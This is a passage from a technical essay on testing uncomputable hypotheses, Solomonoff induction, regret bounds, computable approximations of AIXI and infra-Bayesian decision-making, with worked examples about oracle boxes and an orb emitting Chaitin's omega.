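For example, for each $k$, a level-1 statement is that a program searching for a pair of twin primes above $k$ stops. The level-2 statement is that for some $k$ the search never stops, which means there are only finitely many pairs. If a hypothesis gives the level-2 statement a verdict of 1, with $k$ equal to a million, the tester waits for the level-1 verdict on the search above a million. If that verdict is 1, the two entries contradict each other. If it is 0, the tester runs the search, and finding a pair refutes the hypothesis.

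The tester catches every false list this way. If the lowest level containing an error is level 1, running the program reveals the error. If it is a higher level, all the entries one level down are correct, so the wrong entry contradicts at least one of them, and the tester reaches that correct entry after finitely many observations. The tester needs no information about which mathematical statements are true. But the complete correct list contains the answers to questions on every level of the hierarchy, so no formula of arithmetic can define it, and therefore no program can compute it.

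Without the numbers, each observation is a plain 0 or 1, and a false verdict of 1 may never be contradicted at any definite time, because the required $k$ could always come later in the list. The bare list of verdicts is refutable only in the limit, which is why the bottom row of the table gives no guarantee even for two possible values.

Kelly and Schulte constructed their example to make this point, and they ask whether any hypothesis of real scientific interest has the same property. They mention research on uncomputable predictions in physics as a possible source of such hypotheses, but say it has not yet produced problems as hard as many of their results need.

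### Kosoy's claim about complete hypotheses

When Kosoy objected that no realistic agent can receive an arbitrary whole number in one observation, she also stated a general principle: if some computable procedure can asymptotically test a complete hypothesis about the environment, the environment that hypothesis describes must be computable. She had made a similar claim about credences in the earlier debate and said it could be made into a theorem.

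Kelly and Schulte had already proved the principle for an observer who watches a stream with finitely many possible values. A tester whose credence tends to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false can decide the hypothesis in the limit by answering "true" whenever the credence is above one half. The predictions are then computable, by the result in the first column of the table. With infinitely many values the principle is false, as the box with exact numbers of steps shows. Kosoy's limit on what an agent can observe at once excludes that case.

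Kelly and Schulte's paper also shows how to write unbounded observations as a stream of bits. The digits of each number go in the even positions, and a 1 in an odd position marks the end of the number. A stream codes a sequence of numbers only if end marks keep coming, and the claim "after every position there is a later end mark" is refutable only in the limit. Kosoy's counterfeit box, which prints digits without end, depends on this weakness.

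The observer in these proofs does not act, and Kelly and Schulte name experimentation and probability as possible extensions of their work. Experimentation changes little if an agent can ask a box as many questions as it likes, because a program fixes the order of the questions and the theorem applies to the resulting stream of answers.

The situation changes if the agent gets only one question. Suppose a box correctly reports whether one program of the agent's choice ever stops, and then answers nothing more. This hypothesis is uncomputable, and it is complete because it fixes the answer to any question the agent might ask. Still, a computable tester can decide in the limit whether the box's answer was correct. If the box reported "never stops", the tester says "true" and switches to "false" if the chosen program stops. If the box reported "stops", the tester says "false" and switches to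 "true" if the program stops. Its verdict changes at most once. The test doesn't show what the box would have reported about other programs, but no tester, however powerful, could find that out. Kosoy's principle therefore needs either a condition on what a test must rule out or an assumption that the agent can go back and try the options it passed over.

No method, computable or not, can tell a fair coin from every rival hypothesis. Suppose a method settles on "true" for the fair-coin hypothesis on almost all the streams that a fair coin produces. Take any one of these streams, and let the rival hypothesis be that it was bound to occur. If that rival is true, the method wrongly accepts the fair coin. *Identification of Probabilities* (2017), which studies how to learn computable probabilities from data, makes the related point that one sequence may be typical of several hypotheses, so it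 makes no sense to speak of the single true one.

A theorem about probabilities therefore has to limit the rivals. If they are coins with other fixed biases, a short argument confirms Kosoy's principle. Suppose a program tests whether the chance of heads is $p$, and with probability 1 it settles on the right verdict whatever the bias is. Then for some $N$, a coin with bias $p$ has more than a 2/3 chance of getting the verdict "true" at every toss from $N$ onwards. Let

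$$f_m(q) = P_q(\text{verdict ``true'' at every toss from } N \text{ to } m),$$

where $P_q$ is the probability for a coin with bias $q$. This is a polynomial in $q$ that a program can work out. At $p$ it stays above 2/3 as $m$ grows, and at every other $q$ it falls towards 0. To find the first three digits of $p$, say, the program looks for a value of $m$ and a short interval outside which $f_m$ is below 2/3. Since the possible biases form a closed interval, the search succeeds for any desired precision. So $p$ is computable.

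The same reasoning should work for other families of rivals that are mathematically compact. But there seems to be no published theorem for hypotheses that give only probabilities about an environment on which the agent acts, and the box with one question shows that such a theorem would need extra conditions. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) comes close for an observer who doesn't act. It characterizes the hypotheses about an average that a computable method can test while making, with probability 1, only finitely many errors. It also shows that there are properties of the average that no such method can test.

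Uncomputable hypotheses can pass a probabilistic test if they are incomplete. Leshem considers repeated noisy measurements of an unknown quantity and the hypothesis that it belongs to an uncomputable set of whole numbers, such as the numbers of all programs that stop. In this example, the tester first checks whether the average of the measurements stays close enough to a whole number, with a margin that shrinks as the data grow. If it does, the tester runs the program with that number and answers "true" once it stops. With probability 1, the tester's answer eventually stops changing and is correct. Leshem proves this for every set whose membership a program can decide in the limit. The hypothesis is incomplete because it doesn't fix the quantity's value, and each value it allows is a whole number and therefore computable.

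### Where the boxes belong

The table also sorts the boxes that aliens or salesmen might offer.

| Claim about the box | Complete? | Strongest test by a program |
|---|---|---|
| It correctly answers "stops" or "never stops" for every program | Yes | Refutes it in the limit |
| It is an arbitration oracle | No | Refutes it with certainty |
| It gives the exact number of steps, or "never", as one observation | Yes | Refutes it with certainty |
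| It gives the same answers one digit at a time | Yes | Refutes it in the limit |

The theorem about complete hypotheses does not apply to the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle, as described in *On the falsifiability of hypercomputation, part 2*, because many different boxes satisfy that claim. The predictions it does make are easy to confirm, since anyone can run a program that outputs 1 and see that it does. This matches the table's guarantee for incomplete hypotheses that a program can refute with certainty.

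Taylor's constructive oracle may give any sufficiently large number of steps, so her version of the claim is incomplete too. Requiring the exact number makes it complete, but either way, refutation is certain only if the oracle gives the whole number at once.

The strong form of the testability criterion requires that a program be able to decide a hypothesis in the limit. For an agent with finitely many possible observations, only the computable hypotheses meet this requirement among complete hypotheses that predict every observation outright, and the Solomonoff prior gives all of those some weight. Designers who want to admit uncomputable hypotheses can include incomplete ones, or they can require only refutation in the limit. The second option admits the halting function as a hypothesis, though the agent could never settle on its being true.

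### A tester that Bayesians cannot match

Kelly and Schulte also conclude that a computable method can be more reliable than highly idealized Bayesian agents. Their argument depends on how quickly a hypothesis must be rejected. A Bayesian agent has to give a hypothesis probability 0 as soon as the data contradict it. But after a wrong entry, the program that refutes the Hilbert–Bernays list may have to wait for later entries before it can detect the contradiction, and no amount of extra computing time between observations would remove the delay.

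Suppose a Bayesian agent's probability for the list tends to 1 if the list is correct. Then anyone who knew the agent's probabilities could work out the list from them. To find the hundredth entry, they would look for a sequence of more than a hundred observations that leaves the hypothesis with a positive probability, and copy the hundredth observation. Only observations that match the correct list leave it with a positive probability, so the agent's probabilities are at least as hard to define as the list. Therefore, no Bayesian agent whose probabilities are definable in arithmetic can do what the program does, even if the agent has a halting oracle or something much stronger.

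An agent with still greater powers could succeed by giving the list a prior probability of one half. Kelly and Schulte therefore use a second, incomplete hypothesis to defeat a larger class of agents, the hyperarithmetical ones, whose powers extend past all levels of the hierarchy. We can picture this hypothesis using a maze in which every path only leads deeper and a junction may have infinitely many exits. The first observation specifies the maze, and the hypothesis is that the later observations describe an endless walk through it. A program can refute this by waiting for a step that goes through a wall. But some mazes have no endless walk, even though they contain walks of every finite length. In such a maze the hypothesis is already false after the first observation, and a Bayesian agent has to recognize this at once, which no hyperarithmetical agent can do for every maze.

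Both examples need unbounded observations. With two colours, a computable Bayesian agent can handle any complete hypothesis that a program can refute, because the hypothesis's predictions are computable. The agent can give half of its weight to the hypothesis and half to a fair coin. For incomplete hypotheses, a smaller gap remains between what a program can refute and what such an agent can handle. An example is the earlier hypothesis that the lamp flashes green for every program that stops. Suppose an agent's probability for this hypothesis were computable and always tended to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. The agent could then prove that a program never stops by finding data that include a red flash for that program but leave the probability above 0. This would solve the halting problem, so no such agent exists, even though a simple program can refute the hypothesis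 with certainty.

The result also depends on the agent being perfectly coherent. An agent could instead assign the hypothesis a positive probability until the refuting program finds a contradiction. It might for a while believe something that its data exclude, but it would eventually reach the truth. The argument therefore counts against requiring a limited agent to notice every logical consequence of its data, not against using probabilities.

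Kelly and Schulte require success on every possible stream. They note that each Bayesian agent, according to its own prior, reaches the truth about any hypothesis of this kind with probability 1. They leave open whether their standard is too strict or the Bayesian one too lenient, but point out that a program meets the stricter standard here. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, make the more lenient standard precise for agents that estimate an unknown parameter. They prove that, under a condition on how the data relate to the parameter, such an agent converges computably to the truth whenever the true value is random in Schnorr's sense.

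Belot describes how a computable Bayesian agent can match any program at predicting binary data, as opposed to testing hypotheses. The agent starts from a probability of one half and waits for the program to predict the colour of the next flash. If the prediction comes after $k$ steps of computation, the agent moves its probability by $1/10^{k+1}$ towards that colour. It therefore always favours the same colour as the program, but by a tiny margin.

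Suppose a stream opens with $k$ green flashes and then a red one, and the whole stream is the output of program number $k$. A learner can predict it with only one mistake by counting the green flashes and then running program $k$. On other streams this learner may get stuck, because program $k$ may never produce an answer. A computable Bayesian agent can't get stuck, because it must give a probability after any data. Belot proves that if such an agent learns to favour the right colour on all streams of the first kind, then on some of them its probability for the next flash keeps returning arbitrarily close to one half, however much data it has seen.

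## An orb that emits uncomputable digits: hypotheses as methods of prediction

Suppose astronomers find an orb in space that emits one binary digit every second. One of them believes the digits are those of Chaitin's omega, the halting probability of a universal machine. His hypothesis is complete, because it fixes every digit the orb will emit. But a program can calculate only finitely many of these digits, so by Kelly and Schulte's theorem no program can decide the hypothesis in the limit.

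A program can still partly test the hypothesis that the orb emits the digits of omega. By running more and more inputs for longer and longer, it gets estimates that rise towards omega. If the orb's digits spell out a number below omega, the estimates eventually exceed that number, which refutes the hypothesis with certainty. If the number is above omega, the estimates stay below it forever, and the program can't rule out that they will converge to it.

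The Solomonoff prior $M$ gives the astronomer's hypothesis a probability of zero. Even if he is right, this barely worsens predictions made using $M$, although it looks like a serious defect.

### Keeping up with the astronomer

A forecaster who gives probability $p$ to the digit that then appears has a log loss of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. A forecast of one half has a log loss of one bit, whichever digit appears.

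Suppose the astronomer calculates the first ten digits of omega and the orb emits exactly those. Coin tosses would have matched with a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the odds of his hypothesis against coin tossing rise by a factor of 1,024. But he can't calculate any digit after the tenth. Omega's digits have no computable pattern, so he can do no better than give each value a probability of one half, which loses one bit per digit and adds up to 999,990 bits after a million digits.

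A hypothesis that treats every digit as a coin toss loses a million bits, only ten more than the astronomer does. If this hypothesis has prior weight $2^{-20}$, $M$ loses at most 20 bits more than it does. So $M$ is at most 30 bits behind the astronomer, however long the orb keeps going.

Suppose a second orb repeats each digit just after the first orb emits it. A hypothesis that treats the orbs as two separate coins loses two bits a second, while one on which the second orb copies the first loses only one. If the copying program is 30 bits longer, it starts at odds of about one to a billion, but its odds double every second. They are even after 30 seconds and about 1,000 to 1 in its favour after 40. If the second orb ran a million digits behind the first, the program would also have to specify the delay. That would take about 20 more bits, which 20 more matching digits would make up for.

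The astronomer, who thinks both orbs emit omega, also expects the digits to match. Someone else might think both orbs copy a hidden third orb. Apart from the few digits that anyone can calculate, all three beliefs give the same predictions, so $M$ again predicts as well as the astronomer without representing omega.

### Reliability and optimality

Sterkenburg distinguishes two guarantees a universal predictor might offer. A predictor is universally reliable if its forecasts converge, with probability 1, to the true probabilities whenever a computable hypothesis generates the data. It is universally optimal if it predicts about as well as any computable predictor on every stream, whatever generates it.

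Reliability matters only if nature is computable, and Sterkenburg thinks it is hard to assess whether it is. Optimality rests instead on the assumption that a computer could carry out any prediction method people can develop. Sterkenburg compares this approach to Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can show in advance that induction will succeed, but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does.

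If the orb emits the digits of omega, the true probability of each digit is either 0 or 1, and no computable predictor's forecasts approach these values. $M$'s forecasts don't approach them either, so $M$ isn't reliable in this world, though it is still optimal.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that $M$ can converge even on some uncomputable hypotheses. A simple example is a coin whose chance of heads is exactly omega. Consider the computable rule that forecasts heads with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses. After $n$ tosses, it has lost on average about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits more in total than someone who knows the exact chance, or roughly 10 bits after a million tosses. $M$ gives this rule some weight, so $M$'s average extra loss per toss also tends to zero.

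Yudkowsky's 2009 reply to Dai relies on the optimality reading. He wrote that as long as a person reasons computably, "your ratiocinations appear somewhere in Solomonoff induction". On this reading, the hypotheses in the prior are methods of prediction and needn't describe possible worlds. The astronomer predicts by calculating what he can and treating the rest as coin tosses, and some program in the prior does the same.

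### The regret bound

$M$ keeps up with every such method because of the bound already given for bets on uncomputable numbers. Let $\mathrm{Loss}_\nu(x)$ be the total log loss of a hypothesis $\nu$ on the digits $x$, which equals $\log_2(1/\nu(x))$. Since $M(x) \ge w(\nu)\,\nu(x)$, the regret of $M$ relative to $\nu$, which is its extra loss, satisfies

$$\mathrm{Loss}_M(x) - \mathrm{Loss}_\nu(x) \le -\log_2 w(\nu).$$

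The bound holds even for a program that contains the orb's next 1,000 digits. Such a program has no loss on those digits, while $M$ may lose about 1,000 bits. But storing the digits makes the program about 1,000 bits longer, which lowers its weight enough for the bound to allow the difference in loss.

The bound limits only the total loss over the stream. With two orbs, $M$ could do badly on the second orb's digits and make up for it with lucky forecasts of the first's. For this reason, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies patterns that fix only some of the digits. It shows that $M$ can fail to learn even very simple ones. However, a version of $M$ that rescales its forecasts to add up to 1 does learn that the second orb repeats the first, whatever the first emits.

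But it may learn this slowly. If a program of $k$ bits generates the whole stream, the predictor's errors add up to at most about $0.7k$ plus a constant, or about 21 for a program of 30 bits. For patterns such as repeated digits, *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a bound on the sum of the squared errors that grows exponentially with the program's length. For 30 bits, that bound could be around a billion.

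### No program can match every program

Putnam's diagonal argument rules out a computable best method of prediction, even for people who can use only computable methods. A small example shows how badly a computable predictor can perform.

We can use the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ again and set each toss to the side to which the rule gives the lower probability, or to tails if the two are equal. Heads starts with probability 1/2, so the first toss is tails. The probability of heads then falls to 1/3, so the second toss is heads. It returns to 1/2, which makes the third toss tails, and falls to 2/5, which makes the fourth heads. The tosses alternate forever. The rule loses at least one bit on every toss, while a predictor that gives probability 1 to each toss in the alternating sequence loses nothing.

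A designer could mix the rule with the rival that beats it, but the mixture is also a computable predictor, so another stream defeats it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the rival needn't take much longer to compute than the predictor it beats.

A mixture of all computable predictors avoids defeat only because it is uncomputable. Sterkenburg sees this as a serious problem for the optimality reading, which was attractive because it was limited to methods that people can use, and people can't use the optimal predictor.

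### The repair by Solomonoff and Levin

Solomonoff's 1964 paper and Leonid Levin's work around 1970 avoid the diagonal argument by admitting more hypotheses. Sterkenburg explains the idea with functions on whole numbers. No program can list exactly the functions that some program computes for every input. If one could, the function $g(n) = f_n(n) + 1$, where $f_n$ is the $n$th function on the list, would be computable but differ from every function on the list. If the list also includes functions whose programs may run forever on some inputs, $g$ can appear on it without contradiction, because the program for $g$ never finishes when its input is its own position on the list.

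Solomonoff and Levin similarly include machines that may stop producing output. The probabilities of the possible next digits can then sum to less than one, so the resulting lower semicomputable hypotheses are called semimeasures. $M$ is one of them, although it isn't computable. But none of them gives positive probability to any single uncomputable stream, so the astronomer's hypothesis still has probability zero.

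The repair works for the probabilities of whole strings but not for forecasts. The forecast of a 1 after $x$ is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. As a program improves its estimates of both numbers, its estimate of the ratio may rise or fall.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate $M$'s forecasts from below, meaning with estimates that rise toward the true value and never fall. Suppose a program could. We could then build a stream by writing ones until the program's estimate for another 1 passes one half, which must happen eventually because $M$ learns to predict an endless run of ones. We then add a 0 and repeat the procedure. The resulting stream is computable, but $M$ gives each 0 a probability below one half and so never learns the stream. This contradicts the fact that $M$ learns every computable stream. The estimates we can actually compute may fall again, so an estimate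 above one half does not guarantee that the true forecast is above one half.

Anyone forecasting with $M$ would have to decide how long to refine each estimate. If a program could make these decisions, the forecasts would be computable and Putnam's argument would apply to them. If no program could, people couldn't use the method either. Admitting all limit-computable predictors doesn't help, because the diagonal argument works again with a halting oracle. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, also found that no limit-computable mixture dominates every limit-computable hypothesis.

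### How far a program can get

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how closely a program can approximate several versions of the prior. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) does the same for AIXI.

| What the program has to find | What it can achieve |
|---|---|
| The probability that $M$ gives to a string | Estimates that rise to the right value |
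| $M$'s forecast of the next digit, with or without rescaling | Estimates that converge but may move either way |
| The probability of a string under $M$ without the programs that stop producing output | For some universal machines, not even convergent estimates |
| An action for AIXI within a small margin of the best | Settles on one eventually |
| The exactly best action for AIXI | In general, may never settle |

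The last two rows differ because of near ties. If two actions are equally good, which one has the higher estimated value may keep changing, and a program that always picks the higher estimate may switch between them forever. A program that switches only when another action looks better by a clear margin will eventually settle on one. But the regret bound covers only forecasts, so AIXI can still act badly forever if its prior keeps it from testing an action.

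Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts an uncomputable predictor shouldn't mix only the computable hypotheses. This mixture is reliable in every computable environment, and its probabilities sum to one. One answer was that it might be harder to approximate, and Hutter and Andrej Muchnik had conjectured that one such mixture isn't limit-computable. Cole Wyeth's *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (2026) gives a program that approximates another such mixture in the limit. Nobody has peer-reviewed the proof, and Wyeth warns of a small chance of errors.

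The program treats each machine as if it calculated a probability for every string. At every stage, it runs the machine a little longer and turns the results into intervals that should contain the probabilities. If the intervals contradict the laws of probability, it stops collecting them. It then applies a fixed rule to choose one hypothesis that fits the intervals collected so far. If the machine calculates a computable hypothesis, the intervals narrow to that hypothesis. Otherwise the program collects only finitely many intervals, and the hypothesis it chooses is still computable. The weighted sum over all machines is therefore a mixture of exactly the computable hypotheses.

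This differs from the version in the table that removes programs that stop producing output. Wyeth's result weakens the case for admitting semicomputable hypotheses, since both $M$ and the new mixture give limit-computable forecasts. $M$ still has one advantage, which is that it beats the new mixture by an unlimited number of bits on some streams.

Abram Demski had already told Yudkowsky in 2009 that $M$ isn't the only distribution that does as well as every computable method. Other uncomputable distributions dominate $M$, including one by Schmidhuber that no program can approximate even in the limit.

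### Approximations that never agree

One complaint about Solomonoff induction is that $M$ depends on the choice of universal machine. Defenders' standard answer is that any two versions of $M$ give each other positive weight, so their forecasts merge with probability 1. Another complaint is that nobody can compute $M$. Their standard answer is that people can use computable approximations, for instance by limiting how long each program runs.

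Sterkenburg cites a dilemma from the philosopher Sven Neth, who argued in 2023 that these answers don't work together. Two computable approximations need not converge to each other. By Putnam's argument, each gives probability zero to some computable stream, which the other may be able to learn.

Suppose one forecaster uses the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$ and another gives half of her prior weight to that rule and half to the hypothesis that the digits alternate. If the digits alternate, the first forecaster's probability for each digit stays close to one half, while the second becomes almost certain of each digit. Their disagreement about whether the digits will alternate forever also grows as they see more of the same evidence, because the first always gives this a probability of zero and the second's probability rises from one half towards 1.

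Sterkenburg notes that any computable method counts as an approximation of $M$ if we choose a suitable universal machine and time limit. This includes the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which may not look like an approximation of $M$. Defenders could restrict themselves to approximations that agree about which events have probability zero. But then all the accepted approximations would exclude certain computable streams in advance, which Solomonoff induction was meant to avoid.

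They could also say that an agent's real prior is $M$ and that the approximations only help it calculate. They would then have to explain how a physical agent can have a prior that no program can act on. Sterkenburg concludes that the advice to approximate $M$ amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

### What the predictor already has access to

To defend reading hypotheses as methods of prediction, Ebtekar and colleagues replace simplicity with accessibility. A method is accessible if a short program can produce it using anything the predictor can look up, such as stored data, installed software or the internet. They call these resources the predictor's information vantage point.

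They illustrate the idea with a function on the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around to 0 after 18. The data are $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$. Both $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ fit the data, but the first predicts $f(0)=0$ and the second predicts $f(0)=9$. Someone could easily have guessed the first function after one example, but they would have needed to know the data in advance to choose the second before seeing all three.

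Let $q$ be everything the predictor can look up, and let $M^q$ be the version of the Solomonoff prior whose programs can consult $q$. For a rival predictor with code $p$, the paper proves that

$$\mathrm{Loss}_{M^q}(x) - \mathrm{Loss}_p(x) \le \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)} + c,$$

where $M^{p,q}$ can consult the rival's code as well and $c$ depends only on the universal machine. The fraction measures how much the code reveals about the data beyond what is already in $q$. This can be far less than the length of the code. If a rival's code contains a million random bits that have nothing to do with the data, the older bound allows a regret of a million bits and the new one allows almost none.

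The theorem also covers a case in which the astronomer beats the predictor. Suppose he has a small orb that emits each digit a second before the large one does. He then forecasts every digit correctly, while a predictor without access to the small orb keeps losing about one bit per digit. His method is no longer a computable function of the predictor's data, so the original bound doesn't apply. Under the new bound, his advantage can't exceed the information his orb supplies. If the designers connect the small orb to the predictor, the copying hypothesis soon removes that advantage.

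This partly answers the complaint about universal machines, because the predictor can look up any other programming language its designers know. It doesn't resolve Neth's dilemma, because Ebtekar and colleagues set aside limits on computing time, and two approximations with the same information may still disagree forever.

### Using the orb to predict something else

Critics have also asked whether a Solomonoff predictor could use an orb as an oracle. Omega's first 20 digits determine which programs of up to 20 bits ever stop. To find out which ones do, the astronomer can add up the probabilities of the programs that have stopped until the total reaches the number given by those 20 digits. An AI could use the prior's exact values in much the same way.

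Suppose the aliens' sealed box stands next to the orb and answers questions about these programs, of which there are at most about a million. If both devices are genuine, the astronomer can in principle predict all of the answers. His method is a computable rule that takes the orb's digits as input. A Solomonoff predictor gives this rule positive weight in its prior, so its total loss stays within a fixed amount of his. Contrary to what one critic thought, the predictor does not have to attribute the astronomer's successes to coincidence and predict that they will end.

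The orb helps the predictor very little, though. As with the box alone, a program can give all the answers if it contains the number of programs that stop, so the orb saves the predictor only the 20 or so bits needed to store that number. The astronomer would gain even less in practice, because the time needed to extract the answers from omega's digits grows faster than any computable function.

### What a weight on a method means

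Other objections concern what we can learn about the world from the methods reading. Its guarantee is only relative to computable methods, so if they all do badly, $M$ may do badly too, as it does with the first orb's digits.

The guarantee also assumes that human reasoning is computable, which is a claim about the world. In a universe with halting oracles, a brain might contain one. A defender of the guarantee can treat the brain as part of the environment and let the predictor learn from what the person says. As with the orb in the astronomer's pocket, this works only if the predictor receives the person's forecast before the digit appears.

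On the methods reading, when the copying program gains weight, we learn that its forecasts have been good for a program of its length, but not whether the second orb copies the first or both copy a third. So on this reading, Solomonoff induction isn't a complete account of how to find out what reality is like, although some writers present it as one.

The difference hardly matters for prediction, but it does matter for an agent that cares about things it will never observe. Mennen's version of AIXI looks inside each program that could have produced its observations and values what it finds there, such as the crew of a ship beyond the horizon. This makes sense only if the programs are candidates for the world itself. A program may predict the agent's observations well without simulating a crew, so the agent can't use the program's weight to judge how likely the crew is to be alive. Mennen's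 agent therefore needs the worlds reading, and on that reading an agent that gives the astronomer's hypothesis a prior probability of zero does assume that the orb isn't emitting omega.

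## A rule for half of the data: hypotheses that leave the rest open

An agent doesn't have to assume anything about the orb's digits if its hypotheses can leave some observations open. Suppose a device emits an endless stream of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 1 and the odd-numbered bits are the digits of omega. A program can test the rule for the even bits by answering "true" until one of them is 0, so the rule meets even the strong form of the testability criterion. But no computable hypothesis that predicts every bit outright can be true, because a program that calculated the whole stream would also calculate omega, which no program can do.

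Kosoy uses nearly the same example in an interview on Filan's podcast AXRP. A Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to every observation, and an agent can only use probabilities it can compute. She concludes that Bayesian agents hold a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity. They assign this belief probability one, so no evidence can change it.

### Filling in the odd bits

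A Bayesian agent can represent the rule for the even bits only by combining it with some probabilities for the odd bits. A bad choice can stop the agent from learning the rule. Suppose one hypothesis predicts a 1 in every even place and gives each odd bit a 0.99 chance of being 0. Its only rival treats every bit as a fair coin toss. If five of the first ten odd bits are 1, the likelihood ratio is

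$$\frac{(1/4)^{10}}{(0.99)^5(0.01)^5} \approx 10{,}000$$

in favour of the coin. The agent then gives the next even bit about a 50% chance of being 1, although all ten even bits so far have been 1.

Adding a third hypothesis, with 1s in the even places and coin tosses in the odd ones, solves the problem here because omega's digits look like coin tosses. Other streams are harder to fill in. Suppose the odd bits are one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, and the agent forecasts them with the rule $(k+1)/(n+2)$. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the bit that has just stopped appearing, so its forecasts swing back and forth forever. Realizability fails here, and the usual convergence theorems no longer apply.

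The Solomonoff prior contains so many ways of filling in the odd bits that we might expect one of them to be good enough. This is nearly true for the version that rescales its forecasts to add up to 1. Lattimore and colleagues proved that this version learns such rules, but their proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov have since given a full proof, with bounds on the errors. One of their cases is a stream with a 0 in every even place, which is the device's stream with the symbols swapped. The squared errors on the even bits have a finite sum, so the errors shrink to zero whatever the odd bits are. But the sum of the errors themselves has no fixed bound. For arbitrarily large $N$, some choice of odd bits makes the total over $N$ bits at least proportional to $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$. If the device emitted only the even bits, the total would be bounded.

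Without rescaling, the errors may never shrink to zero. Suppose we fix a number $n$ and build a string one bit at a time. Whenever $M$ gives the string followed by some bit a probability above $2^{-n}$, we add the opposite bit. Each step uses up at least $2^{-n}$ of the probability, so the process must stop, at a string whose two continuations each have probability at most $2^{-n}$. But a short program that contains $n$ can print this string, so $M$ gives the string itself a much higher probability. For $n = 1000$, ignoring constants, that probability is about one in a million, so given the string, $M$ assigns a probability of nearly 1 to the stream having ended. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and repeat every bit, so that $M$ keeps giving a high probability to the stream stopping just before a bit that should be predictable. The same construction works if we put a 1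 after every bit instead. $M$ eventually gives the correct even bit a higher probability than the wrong one, but its probability for the correct bit does not converge to 1.

Many practical learning problems resemble this stream. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be very complicated. They show that for classifiers with a limit on running time, the bound on the squared errors grows only polynomially, rather than exponentially, with the length of the classifier's program. If the programs in the prior take the films as given and predict only the labels, even the sum of the unsquared errors is bounded.

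### Borrowing the predictor's own forecasts

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts on the odd bits. The hypothesis and the predictor then have the same loss on every odd bit, so these losses cancel and the usual regret bound applies to the even bits alone.

The ordinary Solomonoff prior can't use this method in general, because $M$'s forecasts are only limit-computable and a hypothesis that copies them may not be in the prior. Kusum therefore gives all programs a reflective oracle, which answers questions about other programs that use the same oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would create a contradiction.

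Her theorem also covers rules that give only a range for the probability of a 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the forecast at step $t$ and the range. If the true probabilities stay within the range, then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t d_t^2\right] \le (K + C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the ranges and $C$ is a constant. For a program of 30 bits, ignoring the constant, the squared errors add up to about 10 at most on average. The expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,000.

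Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) had already proved convergence for a different forecaster. In her proof, each incomplete hypothesis has gamblers in an imaginary market, whose bets are sure to profit if that hypothesis is true. The forecaster sets prices that no gambler can exploit without limit, so its forecasts must approach what the true hypotheses allow.

These results weaken Kosoy's case against Bayesian agents as far as prediction is concerned, since a single predictor can learn the rule for the even bits. They don't protect an agent that also bets on the odd bits. Suppose that before each odd bit the agent may bet on either value, winning 1.1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Whatever probability it gives to a 1, one of the two bets has an expected gain of at least 0.05. If the odd bits always happen to be the opposite of its choice, it loses 1 every time.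 (An agent that thought the bits responded to its bets could learn to stop. But if the whole stream was fixed in advance, that belief would be false.)

### Planning for the worst member of a set

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Appel, replaces each probability distribution with a closed convex set of distributions. Convex means that any weighted average of two members is also a member. The hypothesis $R$, that every even bit is 1, is the set of all distributions under which this has probability 1. The set includes one distribution in which the odd bits are omega's digits and another in which they are coin tosses, and the agent never has to choose between them.

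If $C$ is the set and $U$ the agent's total reward, then the value of a policy $\pi$ is its expected reward under the worst member,

$$V(\pi) = \min_{\mu \in C}\, \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[U],$$

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. An agent that holds only $R$ turns down both bets on the odd bit, since either might lose 1.

Suppose instead that two tickets cost 1 each. One pays 3 if the next odd bit is 1, and the other pays 3 if it is 0. The agent could lose 1 on either ticket alone, so it refuses each one. But it buys both together, since the pair costs 2 and always pays 3. No single probability explains these choices, because refusing each ticket alone requires the chances of a 1 and a 0 to both be below 1/3, and they must sum to 1.

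An agent usually has several hypotheses, each with a prior weight. It finds the worst-case value under each hypothesis and averages these values using the weights. Suppose it gives weight one half to $R$ and one half to the hypothesis that every bit is 1. The first ticket is then worth $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac12(2) = 0.5$, so the agent buys it. The agent plans for the worst only where its hypotheses leave something open. Economists call this kind of openness Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

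### Keeping to a plan after an observation

Suppose the agent gives weight one half to $R$ and one half to the hypothesis that all bits are fair coin tosses. After seeing the first bit, it can keep 2 units or stake them on the second bit, receiving 3 if that bit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. A plan to stake the units regardless of the first bit has a value of 3 under $R$ and 1.5 under the coin hypothesis. The average is 2.25, so staking is better than keeping the 2 units.

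The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. Let $p$ be the probability of an initial 1 in some member of $R$. If the first bit is 1, the weight of $R$ becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac12 p}{\tfrac12 p + \tfrac14},$$

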